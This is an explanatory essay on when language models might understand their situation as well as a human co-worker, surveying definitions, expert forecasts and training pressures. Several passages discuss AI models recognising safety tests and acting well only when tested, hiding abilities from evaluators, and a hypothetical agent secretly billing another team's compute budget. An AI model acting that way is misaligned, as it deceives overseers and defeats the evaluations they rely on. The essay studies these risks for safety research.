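# When language models might understand their situation as well as a co-worker: expert estimates and the reasoning behind them

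## What it means for a language model to know its situation as well as a co-worker does

A language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, basing each piece on the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, as do programs that write software or handle email with little supervision. In AI safety, the study of how such systems could do harm and how to prevent it, *situational awareness* means a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, and its ability to use that knowledge when it acts. This includes knowing that it is a language model, which company trained it, what the user wants, and whether a task is real or an exercise. Employees know the equivalent facts about their own jobs and seldom need to think about them.

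Some forecasters in the early 2020s expected that language models would take another one or two decades to understand their situation as well as a human colleague does. Judging those forecasts requires a fairly precise definition of this understanding, and researchers have offered several that only partly overlap.

### How developers make a language model

Developers build a language model in stages, and each stage can give it a different sort of knowledge about itself. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and have it predict what comes next at every point in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, a procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. The result is a *base model*. It has learned a good deal about language models in general because the text includes papers, textbooks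 and code about them, as Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taken out of context*. But it was trained to produce good continuations of human documents, not to make accurate statements about itself, so if someone asks it to describe itself, it may well continue as a person would.

*Post-training* turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it examples of good answers, then have it produce its own answers and reward those that score well with human raters or automatic checks. Describing itself accurately helps the model earn these rewards. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, said in a March 2023 interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that people find it useful, for example, when a model responds that its training data stops in 2021 and so doesn't cover events in 2022.

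A company that puts the model into a product usually adds a *system prompt*, a text that the model receives before every conversation, with its name, role and rules. In Cotra's example, the prompt for Microsoft's chatbot described it roughly as Bing, codename Sydney, an AI system that searches the web and summarises the answers. The company may also connect the model to tools such as a search engine, a code editor or an inbox. An *agent* is a model with tools and a goal that takes many steps on its own. It has more to know about its situation than a chatbot does, because its actions can damage files and annoy people.

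### From a cluster of skills to a test of action

The phrase "situational awareness" was used in research on humans before it was used in AI, and *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1995 paper by Endsley for it. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) credits Cotra with bringing the phrase into AI safety in 2021. Cotra gave the first full account of it in July 2022, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*.

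Cotra described a cluster of skills: predicting yourself as something distinct from the rest of the world, understanding the outside forces that shaped you and still affect you, knowing where you stand relative to others who may have power over you, and understanding how your actions affect them. She placed examples of these skills on a spectrum. The 
computer-controlled character in a video game is at the bottom because it shows no sign of knowing about a world outside the game. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, was a little higher. With the right prompt it would generate text identifying itself as a language model from OpenAI, but it could not consistently predict text that described its own design and training, so Cotra judged the knowledge superficial. Laboratory mice plausibly have some stable sense of self but no notion of what an experiment is. Dogs can work out that they are less likely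 to be scolded if they steal food while nobody is looking, and schoolchildren draw subtler conclusions about their teachers. She put two examples near the top: a literature student who knows how the professor's politics affect the marks, and an associate at a law firm who knows that drinking with colleagues after work will affect who makes partner.

The law-firm associate is the closest thing in this literature to a co-worker standard. Her knowledge of her situation concerns particular people, and she adjusts her behaviour to it. None of it is technical, and nobody wrote it down for her. Cotra thought a model that could do scientific research on its own would probably understand its situation in *more* detail than the associate understands hers.

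Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, took over the term and tightened it. For them it is the skill of picking out which abstract knowledge bears on the model itself and on the context in which it runs, and of applying that knowledge when choosing actions. They listed the sort of thing a highly aware model would know and be able to use:

- how people will respond to its behaviour, and especially what its supervisors are looking for and what would displease them;
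- that it is a machine-learning system running on physical hardware, and which algorithms and data its makers probably used;
- which interface connects it to the world, and how other copies of it might be at work.

The last item has no human counterpart, since no employee has to consider that a thousand copies of her may be answering the same complaint. Ngo and colleagues also made situational awareness testable by linking it to behaviour. They cared mainly about models that use facts about themselves without being prompted to.

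In a February 2023 talk, *"Situational Awareness" Makes Measuring Safety Tricky*, Cotra called the concept a "promissory note" that measurement would probably break up into finer pieces. She expected no sharp line between models that have situational awareness and models that lack it. The talk put more weight on the psychology of the people behind the model. An aware model would have some sense that the company hires contractors to compare its answers, and that they favour answers that fit their idea of how an AI should behave.

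She also drew an analogy with arithmetic that is relevant to every test in this area. Small language models had memorised that 2 + 2 = 4 but could not carry the tens. Larger ones seemed to have learned something closer to a set of rules, which they applied imperfectly to new sums. In the 80,000 Hours interview, she guessed that the models of early 2023 were still only memorising facts about themselves. They often gave the right company and date when asked, but showed no clear sign of an understanding they could apply in new ways.

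Berglund and colleagues gave the strictest definition. A model is situationally aware, on their account, if it meets three conditions:

1. It knows the full development process of models like itself (training, testing, evaluation, deployment) in technical detail, about as well as a human machine-learning engineer does.
2. It can recognise which stage of that process it is in, wherever the stages differ enough for anyone to tell.
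3. Its knowledge on both counts is *self-locating*.

Berglund and colleagues explain the last condition with a case from analytic philosophy. Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads a newspaper story about an actor named Brad Pitt. He now knows several facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is the man in the story. If the newspaper reports that Brad Pitt must take a daily medicine for a serious illness, he will not look for the medicine until he realizes the story might be about him. Similarly, a model could have textbook knowledge of how companies train and test language models but never apply it, because nothing connects "models of this type" with its own next answer. They judged that base models at the level of GPT-3 did not meet the second and third conditions.

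Owain Evans, that paper's corresponding author, explained the idea more simply in a 2024 interview, *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. He asks whether a model knows its identity (does GPT-4 know that it is GPT-4?), whether it knows its environment (does it know that it is in a web app, chatting with a user in real time?) and whether it can use both kinds of knowledge to act rationally. One task from his group tests the third ability. The model receives one instruction addressed to humans and another addressed to AIs, such as to answer in English or in German, and must follow the one that applies to it. Evans found this surprisingly hard for many models of the time, and he suspected that training had mostly accustomed them to following a single instruction. A model can therefore say that it is an AI in one conversation and still act as if it were human in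 another.

Later researchers have divided the subject in other ways. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, separate self-knowledge, inference and action, much as Evans does. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes five ascending levels, from a system recognising itself as an AI, through telling an evaluation from real use and understanding its own training, to reasoning about how its outputs will affect its future and predicting its own behaviour. Li and colleagues restrict "situational awareness" to a model's grasp of its environment, and treat self-knowledge and the understanding of other people separately. They count puzzles about stacking coloured blocks towards situational awareness. Because the definitions differ, two scores for situational awareness may be barely related.

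The choice of measure can even reverse the conclusion. Uuk and colleagues reviewed studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for situational awareness "weakly implausible", their label for evidence that leans against a property but has significant flaws. Stricter scoring would have changed the rating to "highly implausible", and more generous scoring could have changed it to "weakly plausible". The underlying difficulty, as in Cotra's arithmetic problem, was that the studies could not separate self-knowledge from memorised answers.

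### A yardstick in five parts

There is no agreed test for whether a language model knows its situation as well as a co-worker does. We made the table below by combining the published definitions with what employers expect of competent staff. Throughout, we say that a person or model knows a fact if they change their behaviour appropriately when the fact changes.

| What a competent colleague knows and uses | In a workplace | In a language model |
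|---|---|---|
| 1. What I am and what I can do | A translator who reads French but not Dutch passes the Dutch contract to someone else. | A model without web access declines to give last night's election result and does not make one up. |
| 2. Who is asking and what they expect | An accountant gives the board one page and the auditor the whole ledger. | An email assistant treats an order inside a stranger's message as something to report to its user, not something to carry out. |
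| 3. What stage of work I am in, including whether this is a test | A pilot knows the simulator from the aircraft. | A coding agent works out whether a database is a scratch copy, a customer's live system or a prop in an evaluation. |
| 4. The history and people of this workplace | An engineer knows why the team dropped a supplier two years ago and who will object if it returns. | An agent finds out why an odd piece of code exists, and who depends on it, before deleting it. |
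| 5. How to act on all this in a new case | With the manager on a flight, a salesperson judges which discount she may promise an angry client. | An agent that loses access to a tool halfway through a job judges which workaround its employer would accept and which needs permission. |

All the definitions, from Cotra's to Evans's, include knowledge of oneself in some form. Knowledge of who is asking comes from Cotra and from Ngo and colleagues, although researchers were slow to test it. As late as 2025, *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* noted that earlier work had left open whether models can tell whom they are dealing with. Knowledge of the stage of work is Berglund and colleagues' second condition in plainer words.

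The formal definitions include almost nothing about knowledge of a particular workplace, and Cotra's associate is the best precedent for including it. This is also the kind of knowledge in which a model's position differs most from an employee's. Training can teach a model public facts about the company that built it, but not about last month's quarrel between two departments at a customer's office, so somebody has to give the model the records or let it keep notes. A new employee has the same gap on her first morning and closes it over some weeks, largely by being present at work.

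In her 2023 talk, Cotra said that a model's knowledge of its situation is less impressive when the prompt states the facts in plain English. That is right for a researcher who wants to know what training alone produces, but it matters less for a co-worker standard, because employers tell new staff what their job is and who they report to without thinking less of them. A competent colleague differs from someone who has merely read the handbook by making sensible decisions in cases the handbook left out, which is the ability in the last row of the table.

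A model can also be strong in some rows and weak in others. Berglund and colleagues' first condition requires a machine-learning engineer's understanding of how models work, and few office workers could explain their own brains that well. A model might far surpass any colleague in this kind of self-knowledge and still not know whom to ask before it changes the payroll file. "Co-worker level" here means competence in all five rows at once.

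### Neither consciousness nor general intelligence

None of this requires a model to have experiences. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she meant a type of knowledge and the inferences one draws from it, and that a model can understand its situation as it understands chemistry or Python. She disagreed with some researchers who had objected that the concept carries hidden assumptions about consciousness. Ngo and colleagues likewise warn against confusing the term with notions of awareness in philosophy or psychology. Li and colleagues define awareness functionally, as the capacity to represent and use information about a target, but they measure it because they regard it as a practical proxy for consciousness. The forecasts of this milestone need only the definition, which one can accept without treating awareness as a proxy for consciousness.

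A language model could know its situation as well as a co-worker does without being artificial general intelligence (AGI) or transformative AI, two milestones that are easily confused with this one. AGI has many definitions. Ngo and colleagues use the term for AI that applies general cognitive skills at or above human level across a wide range of tasks that matter in the real world, such as writing software or running a company. Cotra defines transformative AI as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future through an explosion of research and development.

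Suppose a firm tries out a model as a bookkeeper. The model knows that it is a language model, that it cannot see the bank account, and that the finance director wants cautious figures. It also correctly recognises this week's ledger as a trial run with invented invoices, so it passes the first three rows. The firm then gives it the real month-end accounts, which take many steps. Cotra remarked in March 2023 that people click the right button or fill in the right field with something like 99.99% accuracy, while models managed many things at 80 or 90%. At 90% a step, with independent errors and no chance to correct them, the model would get a chain of twenty steps right about 12% of the time. That is too unreliable for a bookkeeper, even one who understands the job well.

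*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Ngo, 2023) makes the same distinction in a list of predictions. Ngo gave better than even odds that neural networks would have "human-level situational awareness" by the end of 2025, but he expected the best humans to still be better at robustly pursuing a plan over several days. He used the term to mean that the networks would understand that they are neural networks and how their actions connect with the world. That is close to the first row of the table and far short of the law-firm associate's understanding.

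A model might also be highly capable without understanding its situation. The blogger ArtirKel, whom the 80,000 Hours interviewer quoted to Cotra, could imagine a system that does general-purpose science and engineering with no concept of itself. Cotra agreed that developers could probably build such a system if they tried. She doubted that they would, because they were already making their models more useful by telling them what they were.

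### Why safety researchers want a date

Before releasing a model, a company tests whether it tells the truth, refuses dangerous requests and leaves alone files it has no reason to touch. These tests are useful only if behaviour during them predicts behaviour afterwards, and situational awareness can make that prediction unreliable. Cotra gave 80,000 Hours a deliberately silly example. TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, consists of questions that many people answer falsely, such as what happens when you break a mirror. Suppose a model believed that breaking a mirror brings seven years' bad luck, and cared about that belief, but also recognised the test and understood which answers the testers wanted. It would score perfectly and still act on the superstition everywhere else. Test results alone can't distinguish a model that behaves well only when tested from one that always behaves well.

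In her talk, Cotra gave an example of how this could make good news ambiguous. She described a graph, with invented figures, of how many carefully made examples it takes to train a model not to flatter its users. A model with 10 billion adjustable numbers needs tens of thousands of examples, one with 100 billion needs a thousand, and one with 10 trillion needs perhaps three. Larger models may be naturally inclined to behave well, or they may just grasp more quickly what their trainers want to see. In the second case, the graph would look the same however the models behaved once nobody could correct them. Cotra concluded only that such measurements take more care to interpret once models understand their position.

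Berglund and colleagues describe how a model could pass a safety test that it has never taken. Researchers publish their tests in papers and put the code online, both end up in the training text, and a model that recognises a test can use what it learned there. Their experiments checked a simplified form of this ability. Safety tests would then fail without anyone noticing, because the results would look good. Besides situational awareness, this outcome requires the model to have aims that conflict with its overseers' aims and, in the most dangerous cases, the ability to plan far ahead. In the 2024 interview, Evans thought strong situational awareness was very important to such deception, though not absolutely necessary, because a model that is confused about what it is would struggle to keep deceiving its overseers. A model with harmless aims does no damage by recognising a test, but its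 testers still learn less from the result than they think.

When an audience member suggested something like keeping a model ignorant of its situation, Cotra agreed that this was one real way to control it, but said it would be hard to do. To make a model in 2025 believe it was still being trained in 2023, developers would have to remove every clue that the system was already in use everywhere and had changed the world. They would also be withholding information that makes the product more valuable.

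By 2025 there was some evidence for this worry. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites a finding by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment (whether its aims match those its developers intend) and often understood their precise purpose. This ability belongs only to the third row of the table. A model can make a safety test less informative even if it knows nothing about an office's history and can't do a month's bookkeeping, so the ability that matters most to testers may arrive well before a model could pass for a colleague.

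## Estimates made between 2020 and 2024, and what they were estimates of

Between 2020 and 2024, safety researchers mostly estimated when a very large training run would become affordable, when models would manage a job lasting several days, and when AI would transform the economy. Some of these estimates were ten to twenty years away, but those were for transformative AI and the computing power it might need. None of the estimates below puts co-worker-level awareness that far off. Only one gives a date for situational awareness, which Richard Ngo predicted in 2023 would arrive in less than three years.

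### The 2020 forecast and the year 2036

Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors report, which she worked on in 2019 and early 2020, compares neural networks with the human brain to estimate when developers could afford enough computation to train transformative AI. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours in March 2023, said that in 2020 she gave such AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. That was sixteen years away, within the ten-to-twenty-year range.

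The interview alone is not enough evidence to treat 2036 as Cotra's median. The figure is Wiblin's, and Cotra neither confirmed nor corrected it before describing how her views had changed. Her own description of the report is more tentative. Her reviewers at the time doubted that so drastic a change was plausible within a couple of decades, so she set out to investigate the idea sceptically. She made what she called a "somewhat conservative" argument that a crude, brute-force way of training might work, and that enough computation for it might well be available within the next couple of decades. Someone could accept this argument and still think the change less likely than not to happen by 2036.

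Ngo summarised the same work for 80,000 Hours in late 2022 but gave no median. He separated the computation needed to run a network from the computation needed to train it. Citing a report by Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy, he said the world already had enough computation to run the equivalent of a human brain. Training a network of that size to do something useful takes far more, and how much more depends on the training method and the data, which nobody knew yet. As Ngo understood Cotra, she thought such training was plausible before the end of the decade and likely in the decades after it.

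Both versions concern what developers could afford to train, not when a model will realise that it is a model. That might happen in a much smaller network if the training text and the system prompt make the fact easy to pick up.

### Ngo in late 2022

Ngo was working on AI governance at OpenAI when he gave that interview, and had previously been a research engineer at DeepMind. He and Rob Wiblin recorded it a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Wiblin and Keiran Harris published it on 13 December 2022 as *Richard Ngo on large language models, OpenAI, and striving to make the future go well*.

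Ngo's everyday example of situational awareness was going to buy matches at a grocery store where he had never bought them, because he knows such stores stock them. He thought no AI system of the time was particularly good at the equivalent. Programs that played the video game StarCraft weren't aware that they were programs playing a game. Language models came closer, since they could explain quite well what a language model is and how developers train one, but they didn't use that knowledge to choose their own answers.

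He expected this to change because people wanted assistants, and a really helpful assistant has to know what it can do, who is giving it instructions and what that person expects. He gave no year, but said he saw no clear barrier between the systems of 2022 and systems aware of the context of their own behaviour.

Ngo came closer to giving a date in another remark. He worried that a model might understand that its developers were testing it for some ability and choose to hide that ability. He did not expect this to be much of a problem over the next couple of years, but he expected it to grow after that. A model that does this needs both awareness of the test and a goal that hiding the ability would serve, so we cannot infer from the remark when he expected the awareness alone.

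Ngo had reasons both to expect fast progress and to avoid naming years. He had asked GPT-3 what an AI should do in various situations and was surprised that it produced a range of sensible strategies. He granted that writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, but the gap looked smaller than he would have guessed a few years before. Researchers were also struggling to invent tests that models would not master within a year or eighteen months. But when Wiblin asked for the best case for staying calm, Ngo replied that most specific arguments about the future turn out to be wrong, and he counted much of his own paper among them.

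Wiblin's question is one of the few places in these interviews where the familiar range of years appears: he spoke of being alarmed about where AI might be in "10 or 20 or 30 years". He used the same three numbers with Cotra a few months later, in an analogy about aliens who announce that they will reach Earth within the next few decades but don't say what they want or what they can do. Both times he was talking about advanced AI in general, to set up a discussion rather than to make a forecast.

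### Cotra's range in March 2023

In 2020, Cotra was defending the idea that transformative AI was even possible within decades. By the time she spoke to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had released GPT-4, and journalists were asking her whether an AI that scored 95 on an IQ test meant the world would end in a couple of years. She told them that the model had seen far more IQ tests than any person has, and that people also do better with practice. Her own estimates had moved earlier, like everyone else's.

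When Wiblin asked for dates, she said they depended on how easily developers could combine many short efforts by a model into a longer piece of work that somebody would pay for. Models were already superhuman at some very short tasks, such as writing a page of code. Her example of longer work was a software project that would take a person three days and some back and forth with a manager. Transformative capabilities could arrive within a few years if combining short efforts proved easy, or take 15 years or more if it proved hard. She saw a smaller chance that the whole approach would hit a fundamental limit and take much longer still.

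These figures are what Cotra would expect under different answers to one question. She attached no percentages to them, so they should not be read as a confidence interval. She thought the question was still open, as it had been when she wrote the 2020 report. She said the evidence since then leaned towards the quick answer, and a good part of that evidence was that so many people now had the incentive to make it work.

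The cost of training explains some of the gap between the two ends. Cotra guessed that GPT-4 had cost around $100 million to train, which many technology companies could spend on a gamble. They could perhaps gamble on the next step up too. If transformative abilities appeared while training was still in that price range, they would appear soon. Otherwise the next models would cost billions, and developers would train them less often and work harder to get the most out of each one. She did not know whether that would slow progress much. Simple tricks, such as telling a model to think step by step, might keep it going.

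She also had a technical reason to think that less training might be enough. Her 2020 report had compared training both to evolution and to what an animal learns in its lifetime. The lifetime comparison implied less computation, so it was at the low end of her range. In 2023 she still thought neural networks resembled a sped-up evolution somewhat more closely than lifetime learning, but recent successes had moved her towards the lifetime comparison.

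At one point she gave an estimate in models instead of years, expecting some intermediate steps between GPT-4 and systems that could pose a risk of taking over, but perhaps no more than a couple. She guessed that going from roughly human-level systems to far superhuman ones would then take months.

Cotra gave no year for situational awareness, though much of the interview was about it. She thought it "pretty likely" that a model would eventually develop it if developers kept doing whatever made their systems most useful. The lack of a date is consistent with her talk the month before, in which she had said there was no sharp line. If the ability grows by degrees, someone has to pick a threshold before anyone can estimate when a model will reach it.

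### Ngo's thresholds

Ngo did pick thresholds, at almost the same time. He posted his predictions on Twitter around the end of March 2023, judging by his statement that the end of 2025 was then 2.75 years away. He then wrote *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, which combined them with an earlier idea.

The idea was to stop asking whether a system is AGI and to ask how long a task it can handle. In Ngo's scheme, a system is a *t*-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have time *t* to do the task. He illustrated six values of *t*:

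| Time the experts get | Examples of what the system must do better |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Answer trivia questions, recognise objects in pictures, tell whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short text or video, look up facts, do simple jobs on a computer |
| 1 hour | Sit exams, write short articles, do most white-collar tasks, such as diagnosing a patient |
| 1 day | Negotiate business deals, develop new apps, review scientific papers |
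| 1 month | Supervise large projects, become proficient in a new field, make novel scientific discoveries |
| 1 year | Almost everything, since people can usually split longer projects into parts |

The comparison is with experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks. Most people can't code, for example, so it makes little sense to ask whether a program codes better than they do. Ngo ignored how much computation a system uses, reasoning that the hard part is usually doing a task at all.

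By this measure he rated the systems of early 2023 as 1-second AGIs that were close to being 1-minute AGIs and a couple of years from being 1-hour AGIs. A few months earlier he had told 80,000 Hours, more roughly, that it was hard to find something a person could do in one to three seconds that language models could not, and easier to find something that took a person one to five minutes. He had worked out the scheme about two years before he published it. He thought it deserved some credit for describing what had happened since, but noted a bias in its favour, because he would not have published it if he had changed his mind.

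Ngo gave several reasons why longer tasks should be harder for language models. Staying coherent over time is hard even for people, although evolution presumably selected for it strongly. The longer a model works on something, the further it gets from the situations it was trained on. Training on long tasks also takes more computation, and each attempt takes more real time, so developers collect fewer examples. Ngo added that current network designs might be badly suited to long tasks, but he gave this little weight because he expected somebody to find a fix.

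Besides human-level situational awareness, Ngo gave better than even odds that by the end of 2025 neural networks would:

- beat any human at any computer task that a typical white-collar worker can do in ten minutes;
- design, write and distribute whole apps on their own, though not the most complex ones;
- do better than most peer reviewers of scientific papers;
- write better multi-step plans than any one person could across a wide range of fields.

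The last of these caused the most argument. Ngo explained that he did not mean AI would beat the best specialist in each field. He expected AI to write better business plans than any single person would, on average across all the businesses that have hired the consultancy McKinsey. He also thought a written plan is of limited use, since good plans often amount to trying something and seeing what happens. He expected the best humans to stay ahead at pursuing plans over several days, writing novels and making scientific breakthroughs.

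For most items he expected about two years, but he set the deadline at 2.75 years because other people would judge the results by different standards. He said the predictions were mostly intuition, informed by the scheme and not by anything he knew from working at OpenAI. A reader set up prediction markets on them, but hardly anyone traded.

The scheme also helps to place the co-worker standard on a time scale. A model can show within minutes that it knows what it is and who is asking, but a new employee needs weeks to learn the history and people of a workplace. Ngo put becoming proficient in a new field and supervising large projects at one month, and he offered no date for a 1-month AGI. His 2025 prediction therefore leaves open when a model would know a workplace as well as a colleague does.

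### Longer waits, and different questions

Some people expected to wait much longer, or doubted that the ability would appear at all. Cotra told Wiblin that some researchers suspected deep learning (the training of large neural networks) faced a hard barrier, and might give a model every other concept it needed but not a concept of itself. She had not heard anyone explain, step by step, how a system could be a really useful assistant without that concept.

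A post about situational awareness on the blog Nintil divides people into those who expect "the kinds of systems that could be problematic" in a few years and those who expect them only after a very long time. The blogger leans towards the second group. This isn't a forecast of situational awareness either. A model might know exactly what it is but be too weak to cause problems, so someone could consistently expect awareness soon and problems much later.

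Interviewers who try to collect opinions across the field face the same difficulty. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews published by the research organisation FAR AI, warns that people understood the questions somewhat differently and so often answered subtly different ones. The interviewer chose people partly for diversity of opinion and background, partly for seniority and partly because they were easy to reach. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's older and more influential organisations, took part, although the interviewer approached several of its staff. An average from such a sample would not represent the field's view, and if people were asked when AI will reach human level, the average might combine answers to different questions.

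### How one date came to serve for three events

These conversations mix together three events: a model comes to understand its situation, a model becomes an assistant that can do long jobs, and AI transforms the world. Ngo argued that a really helpful assistant must understand its situation. Cotra made her date for transformative AI depend on whether models could do a three-day programming job. Anyone who accepts both connections can easily end up using one date for all three events.

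But if transformative AI requires a model that understands its situation, it follows only that this understanding will come no later than transformative AI. Suppose that transformative AI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2036, and that there is a 90% chance it would understand its situation if it did arrive (the second number is invented for the example). Then the chance that some model understands its situation by 2036 is at least 0.5 × 0.9, or 45%. It could also be 99%, because models might acquire this understanding a decade before transformative AI arrives. A forecast for transformative AI thus sets a minimum on the probability of awareness by a given year, and a reader who uses the same date for awareness will probably expect it too late. For people who rely on safety tests, expecting awareness too late is more dangerous than expecting it too early, because they will trust the tests for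 longer than they should.

Developers might deliberately build a capable system that knew little about itself, as Cotra granted, and the more likely they are to do so, the lower the 90% should be. The argument for the minimum also applies only to knowledge that a transformative system would need. A system that automates research would probably have to know what it is and what its instructions mean, but it might never learn who in the accounts department objects to what. A full co-worker standard also requires such knowledge of a particular workplace, so models could in principle meet it only after transformative AI arrives.

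The assistant Cotra describes could also arrive some time before transformative AI. Cotra's three-day software project falls between the 1-day and 1-month levels of Ngo's scheme, and Ngo placed novel scientific discoveries at one month. A model could finish the project to the manager's satisfaction and still be unable to do the research that would make AI transformative. Cotra's "few years" therefore depends on developers getting through the remaining steps quickly once a model can do the three-day project.

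The table below keeps the events apart.

| Who, and where | When | Event | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, as reported by Wiblin on 80,000 Hours | 2020, reported in March 2023 | Transformative AI | 50% by 2036; Cotra did not confirm the figure | Enough computation for brute-force training |
| Cotra, as summarised by Ngo on 80,000 Hours | Late 2022 | Training a network that does as much computation as a human brain | Plausible before 2030, likely in the decades after | Comparisons with the brain |
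| Ngo, on 80,000 Hours | Late 2022 | Models apply what they know to their own situation | No date | Helpful assistants need it, and he saw no clear barrier |
| Cotra, on 80,000 Hours | March 2023 | Transformative AI | From a few years to 15 or more, with a smaller chance of much longer | Whether developers can build long jobs out of short tasks |
| Cotra, on 80,000 Hours | March 2023 | Situational awareness | Pretty likely "eventually" | Developers train models to be useful |
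| Ngo, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* | About March 2023 | Human-level situational awareness | More than 50% by the end of 2025 | Mostly intuition, informed by his task-time scheme |
| Ngo, in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* | 2023 | A 1-hour AGI, which does most white-collar tasks | A couple of years | Models were already 1-second AGIs and close to being 1-minute AGIs |

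## Why training and commercial demand push models to understand their situation

Cotra and Ngo expected models to come to understand their situation because this understanding makes them more useful, and customers pay for useful models. If they are right, ordinary product development will produce this understanding even if no company sets out to create it. The evidence is much better for some steps of this argument than for others.

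### What each stage of development rewards

A base model learns whatever helps it predict the next word, and a good deal of what people write is about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) had to replace 9.3% of a large collection of web pages to filter out text about AI, including fiction about sinister machines. To predict such pages well, a model has to know how companies train, test and sell language models. Cotra argued in her 2023 talk that a model would have chances to predict even better if it understood its own training more than superficially, so training would push it toward that understanding.

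A model can know about language models without knowing that it is one. Most pages about language models in its pretraining data describe other, older models, and the right next word doesn't depend on which network predicts it. Berglund and colleagues thought a large enough model might still learn what it is. Its picture of the world would already contain earlier models, their makers and their hardware, and adding itself would make that picture more accurate, even if this never improved a prediction. This reasoning is weak, because training strengthens only what reduces prediction error. They said self-knowledge might also help with prediction, but they were unsure how much of it would come from pretraining.

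A system prompt can tell a model what it is, so the model doesn't have to infer it. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that a prompt alone probably produced only a "shallow, brittle, ephemeral" awareness. The model loses the knowledge when the prompt is deleted. She guessed that awareness would last longer if such prompts were combined with training that required the model to work well with people in many different situations. A model trained this way would get more reward for checking its current role than for reciting the same description every time.

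Post-training also teaches a model what people want. Cotra thought people worried too much about an AI cook that serves the family cat for dinner because there is no ham in the fridge. In her view, understanding that the family will come home and be horrified is no harder than understanding physics, and a model that gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down after each attempt learns this naturally. She worried more about training that rewards behavior the raters can't see. For example, a developer might reward a model for writing good code on a small computing budget, and the model might secretly charge some of its experiments to another team. The code would improve while the recorded cost stayed low, so the developer would unintentionally reward the model for knowing which accounts nobody checks, which is also knowledge of its situation.

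Owain Evans later added a qualification, telling the podcast AXRP in June 2025 that the reward in post-training almost never depends on a model's access to its own internal states. A rater, or a program used in place of one, judges only whether the answer helps. A model asked about itself may therefore draw on its training text about language models in general. Evans saw a possible exception where developers reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know something, because doing that well might require it to consult some internal sign of its own uncertainty.

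A company that turns its assistant into an agent gives it tools, files and often a memory of earlier work. A model can make little use of these unless it understands how they relate to it. For example, an agent might find the line "I asked Maria to approve the refund" in its notes. To use the line, it has to recognise that "I" refers to itself in an earlier session, that Maria works for the client, and that her answer may have arrived since. Cotra said that in early 2023 a model could write sound code for connecting to OpenAI's models but could not reliably make the code connect to that same model. An agent needs this ability to hand parts of a job to copies of itself.

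Miller and Rajakumar (2024), in *AIs are becoming more self-aware. Here's why that matters*, give the everyday example of someone who asks an agent to book a venue for a company retreat and would like to know beforehand if it is likely to get the booking wrong. They also expect an agent that understands its users to handle vague instructions better, and they conclude that AI companies have strong incentives to keep improving agents' knowledge of themselves and their users. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also describes the leading companies as now focused on agents that can act on their own across almost all human tasks, a direction it warns against.

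### Memorised answers and a general rule

Every stage of training rewards a model for what it does, and different methods can produce the same behaviour. In Cotra's arithmetic comparison, memorising works only for common problems. There are 810,000 ways to multiply one three-digit number by another, and most appear too rarely in training text for a model to memorise them. A model that gets these products right has probably learned something like the general method.

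The same goes for a model's statements about itself. Developers trained GPT-4 to tell users that it couldn't browse the internet. A model can memorise that sentence, but the sentence becomes false when the company adds a search tool. If a company sells a model with ten tools that customers can each switch off, there are 1,024 combinations, and a model that always describes its abilities correctly is unlikely to have memorised an answer for each. Cotra argued that the wider the range of such questions in training, the more likely a model is to develop the underlying concept. On this view, agents should learn more about their situation than chatbots do because their circumstances vary more.

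She offered this as a guess about models whose workings nobody understood well. There is now a little evidence on how the change from shallow to deep might look. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models learned to make certain decisions well long before they could report faithfully on how they made them, and that the reporting then improved sharply. The paper likens this to "grokking", in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after memorising its training examples. If a model's knowledge of its situation develops the same way, steady progress on tests may give little warning before the model starts to apply it.

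### Learning a role from descriptions alone

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues tested one part of this mechanism, whether a model can read about a role during training and later play it without an example or an instruction. They invented seven chatbots with animal names. For example, Pangolin answers in German, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. They fine-tuned base models (trained them a little further) on descriptions of these chatbots. Then they gave each model a question and a chatbot's name and checked whether it answered as that chatbot would. The prompt never mentioned German or calling codes, and the model could not write out any reasoning first.

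At first this failed. After training on 300 copies of one sentence per chatbot, the largest GPT-3 model scored at most 6%, against 2% before the training, and the researchers attributed the difference to noise in their scoring. When they had ChatGPT rewrite each description in 300 ways, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", accuracy rose to 17%. Replacing a tenth of the repeated sentences with paraphrases was enough to beat the score from before the training. Examples of other chatbots at work did not help unless the training text also contained paraphrases. Real training text is much more like the paraphrased version, since people describe ChatGPT in many different ways.

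Larger models did better. With paraphrases, and with worked examples of three other chatbots, the four GPT-3 models scored 10%, 14%, 29% and 37% on one of the test prompts, from smallest to largest. Part of the gain is unrelated to recalling documents, because small models are also worse at these tasks when the instruction is in the prompt. Even the smallest model could learn to repeat what a chatbot was supposed to do, but acting on the description was harder and depended more on size. Results also varied by task. The largest model was nearly perfect at Quokka's task of always giving the same stock phrase, but with this prompt it never answered in German as Pangolin.

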